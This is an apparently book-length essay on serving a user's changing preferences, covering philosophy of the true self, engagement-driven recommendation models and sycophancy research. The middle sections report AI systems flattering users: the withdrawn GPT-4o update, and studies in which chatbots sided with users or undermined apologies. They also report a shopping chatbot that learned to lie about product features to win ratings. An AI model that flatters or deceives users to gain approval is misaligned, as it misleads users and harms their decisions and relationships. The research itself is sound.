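In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt proposed a way to tell which of two conflicting desires is a person's own. People have *first-order desires* for things and actions, and *second-order desires* about which desires to have. A therapist who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug, to understand it, without ever wanting to act on it. A *second-order volition* is a stronger kind of second-order desire, a wish for a particular desire to move you to act.

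Frankfurt compares two addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that the force that moved him was in some sense not his own. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, has no view about which desire should win. Logs of their drug use could be identical. If Frankfurt is right about the difference between them, no amount of data on behavior alone would reveal it.

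Maya's January request is close to a second-order volition. She expected to want things on impulse, and she asked for help not acting on those desires.

Gary Watson raised the best-known objection in "Free Agency" (1975), which is that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If a desire needs a higher one's approval before it counts as the person's own, the higher desire should need approval from a third, and so on without end. If the second-order desire can count without approval, it isn't clear why the first-order one couldn't. Frankfurt answered that a person can stop the series by committing to a desire decisively. He later compared this to checking a sum, where you can reasonably stop when you have no reason to think another check would change the answer.

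This explains how people can stop reflecting at a point that isn't arbitrary, but they can also stop because they are tired or because everyone around them approves of the answer. Maya, for example, may have been wholehearted about nursing in January because her mother was wholehearted about it.

Watson proposed looking at what people value, meaning what they judge worth pursuing, instead of at layers of desire. But people's judgments can be worse than their impulses. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (1999) discuss Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Huck condemns himself for weakness. Most readers think his affection for Jim shows who he really is, even though it conflicts with his considered judgment. They may be right, or they may be treating whichever part of him they approve of as the real Huck.

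### Whose values pick out the true self

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested this suspicion in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In their first study, people read about individuals whose behavior had changed, and were more likely to say the change reflected the individual's true self when it was for the better. The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives evaluate differently, and people tended to see the true self in changes toward their own values.

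Their third study tested whether people identify the true self with feelings or with considered beliefs. One version described a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men, and another described a man who accepts homosexuality but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. Whether people attributed the belief or the feeling to the man's true self depended on which one fitted their own values, so they did not consistently favor either beliefs or feelings.

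These studies concern what people believe about true selves, so they can't show whether anyone has one. But they do cast doubt on a designer's judgment about what reflects the real Maya. A designer who approves of saving will tend to think the January message does, while one who thinks young people should enjoy themselves may think the clothes she bought do. Calling either one "her true self" presents the designer's values as a fact about Maya.

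### No rational agent inside

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize the idea of a true self. When people choose inconsistently, many behavioral economists treat some of the choices as errors. They try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control, and they judge what is good for the person by whether those preferences are satisfied. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*. They argue that it pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained where this agent's consistent preferences come from.

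They ask us to imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but with perfect information, reasoning and self-control. He knows what each option would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it. Suppose that these facts don't settle which is better overall. SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So correcting all of Joe's errors need not leave him with a consistent preference. If a rational agent must rank the two, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, and it would be odd to say that Joe had it all along.

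Defenders might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective system in the popular distinction between that system and a fast, automatic one. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective system evolved later, as an addition to the automatic one, so there is no reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own. On the snack study, they agree that the time of day is a poor reason to choose a different snack for next week. That shows that something is wrong with the pair of choices, but not whether the apple or the chocolate bar was the mistake.

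They accept that some choices are mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. If an assistant found Maya's usual noodles at a lower price, it could tell her without relying on a theory of the self. They also allow that a model with two systems may fit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Their argument is therefore strongest for people like Joe, who has no settled view about cake, and weaker for people who have said which of their desires they want to resist.

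Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without an inner agent. Beck relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. Structural rationality seems a better basis for an assistant, which could point out that Maya's spending doesn't fit her plan without claiming to know her true self. But Maya could resolve the conflict by spending less or by dropping the plan, and consistency alone doesn't determine which she should do.

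In *The Community of Advantage* (2018) and earlier papers, Sugden develops an alternative that does not require consistent preferences. He describes a continuing person who treats all their past and future actions as their own, whether or not those actions are what they now want. Such a person benefits from more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, and nobody has to decide which of their wants are the true ones. An assistant could therefore model Maya as one lasting person without assuming she has one lasting set of preferences.

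This view fits some of the evidence. Ericson and Laibson note that people rarely buy ways to restrict their own future choices and usually won't pay much for them, which would be surprising if most people saw their impulses as alien forces. However, even someone who knows they have present bias may avoid limiting their options because they can't foresee what they will need. Sugden's account also has an awkward result for Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who disowns the desire he acts on. He may well be responsible for taking the drug, but more chances to take it hardly benefit him.

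### The midnight orders

A purifier would say that hunger, tiredness and present bias distort the fourteen orders, and that the January message is better evidence of what Maya wants. The assistant could test part of this by asking her at the end of one night shift what she would like to eat after the next. The snack study suggests that if it asked on a Sunday after lunch instead, she would underestimate how hungry she was going to be. If she ordered noodles for Thursday in advance, present bias would be a poor explanation of her Thursday orders, and they would look much more like ordinary choices of dinner. If she planned to eat soup at home and then ordered noodles, she would have made the kind of reversal that the formula describes, but the formula wouldn't show that she really wanted the soup.

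On Sugden's view, Maya chose the noodles, and she also chose to ask for arguments against impulse purchases. The assistant can act on both choices, since an argument leaves her free to order. It doesn't have to decide that the Maya who saves is more real than the one who is hungry. Sugden's view and the idea of a true self have different implications for purchases that her request didn't clearly cover, such as dinner after a shift. If the assistant believed it had found her true preferences, it would have a reason to argue against those purchases as well. On Sugden's view, it would first need to ask whether she had meant to include dinner.

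## What happens when systems learn from momentary signals

An assistant can ask Maya whether she meant her January request to cover dinner after a night shift, but companies rarely have answers like that to train on. They have enormous numbers of momentary signals, such as what people clicked, how long they watched and which replies they rated highly.

### From a click to a training target

A recommendation feed ranks items by the actions it predicts the user will take, and the company chooses which actions count. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's feed, which in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, and replies, even angry ones.

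Assistants often learn from comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that fits the raters' choices. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reply wins half the time against one with an equal score, and about 73% of the time against one that scores a point lower. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score well. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users can provide another score.

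Raters usually judge advice before anyone has followed it. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that even recent preference datasets for language models come from single sessions, so they contain little about what a user thinks of an assistant after months of use.

There is a good case for using momentary signals anyway. They are far more plentiful than survey data. They are also hard to fake, since someone can claim in a survey to love documentaries but would have to spend an evening watching them for their viewing history to show it. And a company that follows these signals seems not to need its own view of what is good for people. That is attractive because people readily see their own values in someone else's "true self".

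### When more engagement leaves the user worse off

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to the host of a party where you have just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl because you obviously like chips, or move it because you would rather stop, but can't tell from the empty bowl which you'd prefer. Similarly, the platform in their model can observe only how long its user stays. Its only goal is to make her happy, so greed can't explain what goes wrong.

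The user looks at one item after another. Her reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. For each item, she also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Her impulsive self reacts faster. With probability *p*, an item appeals to it and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". Present bias is one possible cause of this split between the two selves.

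A session then has two phases:

1. While the reflective self wants to be there, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W.
2. Once it has had enough, she stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps her there. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W and gives her nothing.

Adding the phases gives

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

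If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, moreishness has this effect:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that kept making its content more moreish would see sessions nearly triple, which would look like success until the user abruptly quit. Better content could produce equally long sessions. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.93, she again views 14 items on average, but now they are worth 28 to her. The platform can't distinguish these two cases from session length alone.

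Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, because it may also be worth more to her. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + p. The user then does best when p is about 0.55, where she views about six items for a net value of 11.5. A platform that maximizes session length would raise p to about 0.94, where she views almost 20 items and gains nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can fail to be the best for the user for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold her reflective interest for longer while giving her less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. They also prove that if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything on it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement is nearly the best thing the platform can do for its users.

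These results depend on whose enjoyment counts. The impulsive self presumably gets some enjoyment from the second phase, which the model ignores. Someone who, like Infante and colleagues, doubts that people have a rational inner agent could reasonably object to this. Even then, session length would be a poor measure, because a user who is glad she stayed and one who wishes she had left can produce the same log.

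### What it takes to steer a feed

A user who dislikes what a feed shows her could try to retrain it by ignoring what she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead she would have to look for this to be worthwhile.

One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep the listener on the service for longer, so the service would rather play them, and many other listeners want them anyway. Call the listener's reward from the singer *a* and the larger reward from calm music *b*. Refusing the singer costs the listener *a* now and gains *b* − *a* in each later round, once the service has learned. If other users' habits strongly favor the singer, refusing pays only when the listener's horizon, which is roughly the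 number of interactions they take into account, is longer than

b / (b − a)

With b = 10, the listener has to look more than 5 interactions ahead when a = 8, and more than 20 when a = 9.5. So steering is hardest when the tempting option is almost as good as the one the listener wants. Listeners who don't look that far ahead play the singer every time, and the service learns that they like the singer.

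A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Suppose pressing it counts as a loss of 1 unit for the listener, and the singer's songs hold the listener's attention twice as long as calm ones. The horizon needed in the first example then falls from 5 to 3.5, because the listener can express a preference without giving up all of the singer's songs.

These results assume idealized users who know exactly what each option is worth to them, and a system that knows their strategies. Real users know less, which probably makes steering harder. The model also weakens the claim that behavior is hard to fake. If a listener at work skips a song they would have enjoyed, to signal that they want something calmer, a system that treats the skip as dislike will be wrong that evening, when the listener is off work and wants to hear the singer. A person model could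 store "calm music while I'm working" after the listener says it once.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

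Readers rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower (0.18). Its political tweets were also much angrier (0.75) and left readers angrier (0.37). Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

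On average, engagement tracked what people said they wanted, though barely. It was misleading on politics, where anger seems to have drawn responses from people who didn't want more of it.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The tweets in the new feed expressed more happiness and less anger. They also included fewer attacks on the reader's own political side, but about as many on the other side. People's stated wishes were partisan too, so a designer who wanted to correct for that would need a standard other than what users say they want.

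The re-ranking had few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them, so a feed built from the start on what users say they want might look different. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit measured reactions to single tweets. Milli and colleagues mention an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months.

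### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

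OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also found that stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases.

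Some invented numbers show how an added signal can make training favor flattery. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs ratings have the rest, the candid reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the primary signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the scores on each signal are unchanged.

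OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automated tests had good results, but none of the ones that could block a release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it because of their response. OpenAI had measured that response by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test was likely to favor a model that had become better at pleasing people.

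OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The decision to release the model is clearer evidence of the risk in relying on momentary signals, because OpenAI let users' immediate approval outweigh its testers' doubts even though its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time. The company has since said that it will give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

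### How people rate flattering advice

Experiments can separate the effects of flattery from those of everything else that changes in a product update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common flattery is. They gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which other users had judged the writer to be wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. All 11 models are now old, so current ones may do better or worse.

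Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version endorsed what the person had done and the other disapproved. People who talked to the flattering version rated its replies higher and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other.

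In an exploratory analysis of messages to the other person in the dispute, half of the participants who had received flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

A system trained on these people's ratings would therefore learn to make them less likely to apologize. But the experiments measured intentions and letters after a single exchange, and didn't check whether the participants' real relationships suffered. The comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so the differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism.

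A three-week study addresses both problems. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot talked to it about personal matters every other day. By the end, people in the flattering group were less satisfied with their social lives than people in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. They felt more and more understood by the chatbot, even though it kept no memory between conversations. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

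The flattering chatbot had no detectable effect on people's intellectual humility compared with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had one flattering conversation about a conflict were no more likely to blame the other person than people who had a neutral one. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the criticism in their comparison group. Alternatively, neutral replies may also flatter people, since Cheng and colleagues noticed that people often took such replies as agreement.

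Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. The preference for flattery is hard to dismiss as an impulse, because these people had tried the alternatives. But they had tried each style only briefly, and a short conversation couldn't show them how three weeks of flattery would affect their satisfaction with other people.

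The evidence on heavier use is less conclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, across two surveys. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. Participants chose how much to use the service, so some of the link may come from people using it more as their social lives get worse.

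### Ratings given after the outcome

If people rate advice before they know how it turned out, a developer could ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which of three products met it. The researchers first trained a model on ratings given at the end of the chat, and it learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the real value of customers' decisions fell below zero, the score for buying nothing.

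In their alternative, hindsight simulation, another model simulates what happens after the customer decides, such as the television arriving without 8K, and the rater sees this before giving a rating. A rating at the end of the chat depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. Lying doesn't improve the rating if the rater sees a result that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The method can work even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because the chatbot can't influence the errors.

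Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two resulting models:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that stopped at the first row would have thought the models equally good.

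The models were small and are now old, and another AI model supplied the training ratings in place of people. More importantly, the test suited the method, because a buyer could find out within minutes whether a television had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues accept that outcomes that unfold over many stages would need a more elaborate simulation.

### What delayed ratings and surveys miss

Much of what people ask a long-term assistant about has no quick result. If Maya's assistant helps her plan a year abroad, she may not know for several years whether going was a good idea, and by then many other things will have affected how she feels about it. A simulation could give an answer now, but it would have to predict how a future Maya would judge her life, which is much harder than checking a screen's resolution.

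People also don't see the outcomes of choices they didn't make. In the shopping study, those who bought nothing learned nothing more before giving their second rating. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologizing to a friend, that person may never learn that the friendship could have been saved, and may still rate the advice highly a year later. A delayed rating corrects for a false expectation only if the person has since learned that it was false.

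A delayed rating is also a momentary signal, given later in some other mood. It may be better informed, but that doesn't show it should overrule the earlier one. If the system has changed what the user wants in the meantime, she may well approve of the result.

Surveys can measure things that clicks don't, but they produce too few answers to train a large feed on their own. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out when engagement can be trusted. A platform could check whether the changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction, or ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the example with 14 items, if the user says she wanted to see five, her answer shows that the content is very moreish. The platform shouldn't simply minimize unwanted time, though, because people who never open the app also have no unwanted time.

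The quantity of momentary signals is a real advantage, but it reduces only random error, and the signals on Twitter and in ChatGPT were consistently biased in one direction. The claim that such signals are free of the designer's opinions is even weaker. Someone at Twitter decided that two minutes of lingering should count, and someone at OpenAI decided how much weight to give a thumbs-up. Waiting for outcomes also requires someone to decide which outcomes to show people and when to ask them.

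Momentary signals are most useful when the user can judge the result immediately and has little reason to regret it later. OpenAI still finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Maya's fourteen orders are good evidence of which noodles she likes, but not of whether she wants the assistant to suggest noodles before she asks. The assistant could find out by asking her on a few afternoons whether she was glad she had ordered the night before.

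## Whether past, present or future wishes should count

Asking Maya in the afternoon whether she was glad about last night's noodles works because she cares about much the same things at both times. It works less well for choices that change what she cares about. In ten years, she may say she was right to persist if she has become a nurse and grown to love the work, or just as sincerely that she was right to leave if she has gone abroad instead.

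Suppose Maya really did value nursing above almost anything else in January, but by June she really doesn't. The conflict isn't due to noise or impulse, so the assistant can't resolve it by working out which message was a mistake.

### The Russian nobleman

Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of her husband as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

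Usually the person who received a promise can cancel it. A general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order can still call off the attack. We make exceptions when something clouds a person's judgment, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes you promised to withhold. But the Russian is calm and has thought about what he wants. Parfit holds that the Russian's wife can still plausibly consider herself bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists and so can't release her.

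Simon Beck replies in *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) that this reasoning also undermines the young man's plan. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, then the young man signed away somebody else's inheritance. The wife has also aged, so an earlier self of hers made the promise, and it may no longer bind her. Beck adds that if losing one's ideals is like dying, she is now the Russian's widow. Parfit could answer that talk of successive selves only describes weak psychological connections, which come in degrees. That answers the joke about the widow better than the point about the estates. An assistant that treated January's Maya and June's Maya as separate clients would face the same objection, because January's Maya would then have no right to commit June's Maya to anything.

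### Choices that change the chooser

The Russian dreads a change he expects to happen to him, whereas L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about changes people choose. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if you can't know what it is like until you have had it, and *personally transformative* if it changes your values. Having a child, for example, may be both.

Paul's best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, though they can't explain it to a human. You can't decide by imagining life as a vampire, because you don't know what it is like. You also can't simply rely on your friends, because they are judging by a vampire's values. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become.

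Later approval is therefore a doubtful test of a choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments may "nudge" people toward options that leave them better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a problem Paul and Sunstein found with this proposal. When a nudge leads to a personally transformative experience, people may approve of the nudge afterwards only because their values have changed.

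### Margo's directive

The most serious cases involve dementia. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a patient called Margo who had Alzheimer's disease and seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed reading mysteries, although her place in the book jumped from day to day. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, when fully competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now catches pneumonia, should her doctors treat it?

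Dworkin thinks they should follow the document. He separates *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a book, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes one's life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view of her whole life, but she once had one, and no later view has replaced it. Someone who thought it important not to end her life in dependence can be harmed by years of it, even if she enjoys them.

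Rebecca Dresser objected in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995) that the person who would die is a contented woman who does not want to die. She argued that many people take life as it comes and have no overall plan that a pleasant old age could spoil. They also sign advance directives without knowing much about what dementia will be like for them, and they can't reconsider once they have it. Her worry about how informed these decisions are has some support, since even competent older people often change their treatment choices without realizing it.

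In "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between the two, arguing that many patients keep the capacity to value things long after they have lost their grasp of their lives as a whole. A person who values something, rather than just wanting it, thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. One of her examples, Dr. B, had Alzheimer's but took great pride in helping with a research project and dismissed the other activities at his day center as filler. She thinks caregivers should help such a patient live by the values he has now. If a patient has only desires and pleasures left, her argument gives no reason to set aside the earlier values. It is hard to tell from a short description which kind of patient Margo was.

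Designers shouldn't infer much about ordinary users from Margo's case. Dworkin thinks Margo's old document should be followed because she can no longer revise the view behind it, whereas Maya revised hers in June. Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska would all support Maya's wish to travel, but none of them offers a rule for the choices of healthy people whose values will change again.

### Serving only one self

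The simplest rule is to serve the person making the request. Present Maya can explain what she wants and object if the assistant gets it wrong, and on the time-slice view her earlier wishes have no special authority over her. Pettigrew (2018) challenges this rule with an example in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. For an extra £50 now, Erik's pension scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love to go today but probably won't at ninety, yet if only his present tastes counted, he should pay.

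An assistant could instead follow the wishes the user had when they made the plan. This respects the years people spend on their projects, but it can't be right in general. The philosopher R. M. Hare wanted to drive trains when he was a small boy, and it would be odd if that wish had counted when he was a graduate choosing a career. Richard Brandt concluded that past desires shouldn't count at all.

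Bill's case seems to be a counterexample to Brandt. Bill is a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion, but now he is dying, terrified, and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one, which suggests that his past values still matter. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values haven't changed and that he is merely tempted to act against them. Brenda, by contrast, is an atheist who converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, when she expects to live for many more years. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and few people would object when she asks for a priest. If Pettigrew is right, Bill's case shows only that we should resist some temptations, not that values still count after we abandon them.

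The remaining simple rule is to serve the self who will live with the result. People reason this way when they say "I'll be glad I did it." Pettigrew tests this reasoning on Deborah, who wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She knows she would love that child and be glad she hadn't waited. But she would be just as glad about a child she had later, so her future gladness doesn't favor either choice, while her present values plainly favor waiting.

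This rule also rewards people for adapting to bad circumstances. Someone living under an oppressive government could make her later self content by learning to approve of oppression, and the rule might favor that over working for a modest reform.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew's own answer is to count all the selves. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are that person's selves at different times, with the present self as its chief executive. The executive should rely on her own current beliefs, which already take account of what earlier selves learned. Her current values don't incorporate the others' values in the same way, so she has to average them:

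Value of an option = (past weight × past rating) + (present weight × present rating) + (future weight × future rating)

The weights add up to one. With many selves, the sum has a term for each. If the outcome is uncertain, she calculates the sum for every possible outcome and averages the results according to how likely each outcome is.

Each option may produce a different future self, so the future ratings that matter are the ones each self would give the life she actually gets. Pettigrew imagines two pills. One makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The other makes you hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. You can have the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate ice cream. You should obviously choose the first, because you will love the dessert you eat, even though you will end up preferring chocolate ice cream to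 sorbet either way.

Suppose that in January Maya rates nursing 10 and travel 0, but in June she rates them 2 and 8. If she became a nurse, she would later rate nursing 4. If she went abroad, she would later rate travel 5.

| Weights (past, present, future) | Nursing | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| One third each | 5.3 | 4.3 |

In the first row, nursing scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2. The rating of 4 may be an average. If Maya thinks there is an even chance that she would rate life as a nurse at 9 or at −1, her expected rating is 4. Pettigrew answers Paul similarly, by treating people's future values as one more thing they are uncertain about. Paul replies that someone who chooses a life from such statistics is no longer choosing it authentically.

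Nursing wins whenever ten times the past weight is more than the future weight plus six times the present weight. If the future weight is 0.3, a past weight of only about 0.28 is enough for nursing to win. If the past gets no weight, travel wins whatever the other weights are. The method makes the disagreement precise, but people who disagreed about Maya's choice will now disagree about how much weight to give her past wishes.

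The ratings also have to be on a common scale, which is hard to guarantee even within one person. If Maya was simply more emphatic in January, her 10 and 0 might correspond to a 7 and a 3 on the scale she uses in June. With equal weights, travel would then score 5.3 and nursing 4.3, reversing the result in the table. Pettigrew spends a chapter on ways to compare the scales, but an assistant would have only a few messages from which to estimate how they compare.

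### What could justify the weights

Pettigrew gives two reasons against requiring people to weigh their past, present and future wishes equally, even though doing so sounds fair. The first is that it can alienate people from their own decisions. A man who barely identifies with the person he was at twenty or will be at ninety would have to give their wishes the same weight as his present ones.

The second problem with equal weights is that they make it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri is choosing between a job in conservation, which suits her, and one in the police, which doesn't. She expects that police work would change her until she loved its discipline. Suppose she would rate conservation 6 throughout, and police work 2 in the past and present but 18 in the future. Police work then scores higher overall if her future rating gets more than a quarter of the weight. Equal weights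 would give it a third, so she would join the police.

Pettigrew prefers weights that depend on how strongly the present self is connected to past and future selves. One such connection is psychological. Maya in June remembers January well, so by this measure her January self should still count for a good deal. Another connection is similarity of values, and by this measure her January self should count for much less, because her values have changed. The theory doesn't determine how to combine the two measures.

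Weighting by similarity of values also has the odd effect of counting present Maya's ratings twice, once directly and again in determining how much her other selves' ratings matter. Burri (2022), in a *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates the problem by reversing one of Pettigrew's examples. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows he will want to keep the money when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should commit it, because his later values are so far from his present ones. Fernanda would now rather spend that tenth on quirky portraits, but knows she will later want to give it to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits now. Burri thinks it at least reasonable for Fernanda to give her future self more weight because that self's values are morally better. The theory could take moral quality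 into account, but an assistant that did so would be judging its user's values.

A third connection is sacrifice. Blandine spent years preparing for a career in music and studied hard at school so she could support herself. Now she wants to be a physicist, and she has won a university place through her studying. Pettigrew argues that if you justly benefit from a past self's sacrifices, you owe it to that self to give its wishes some weight, much as you might owe something to a grandmother who gave up her hobbies to teach you.

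This seems to help January's Maya, whose savings could pay for the year abroad. But Pettigrew doesn't count an act as a sacrifice if the person did it to get something in return. A grandmother who taught you made a sacrifice if she did it so that you could choose for yourself, but an investment if she did it so that you would go to university. January's Maya saved in order to become a nurse, so by this definition June's Maya owes her nothing. It is strange that past selves should lose their claim on us because they cared about a particular goal, when they would want us to remember that goal.

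Any scheme that favors the present self will also change its advice over time. An assistant using it might have paid Maya's deposit for a nursing course in January, then lost it by booking her flights in June. Economists often treat such exploitable inconsistency as irrational. Pettigrew disagrees. Someone who had wanted to travel all along would have avoided the loss, but if January had been the only chance to choose, that person's choice would have been worse for Maya given what she wanted then. Even if this shows that Maya was rational, she has still lost the deposit.

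Burri concludes that the theory offers useful considerations but limited practical guidance, and doubts that decision theory can do much better. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further. They point out that it is unclear what it means to align an AI system with one person's preferences when those preferences change, and they propose aligning it with the ideal of a good assistant instead. That seems a better starting point than a set of weights, since a good human assistant would talk to Maya before calculating anything, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should say to her.

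### Lang's adviser

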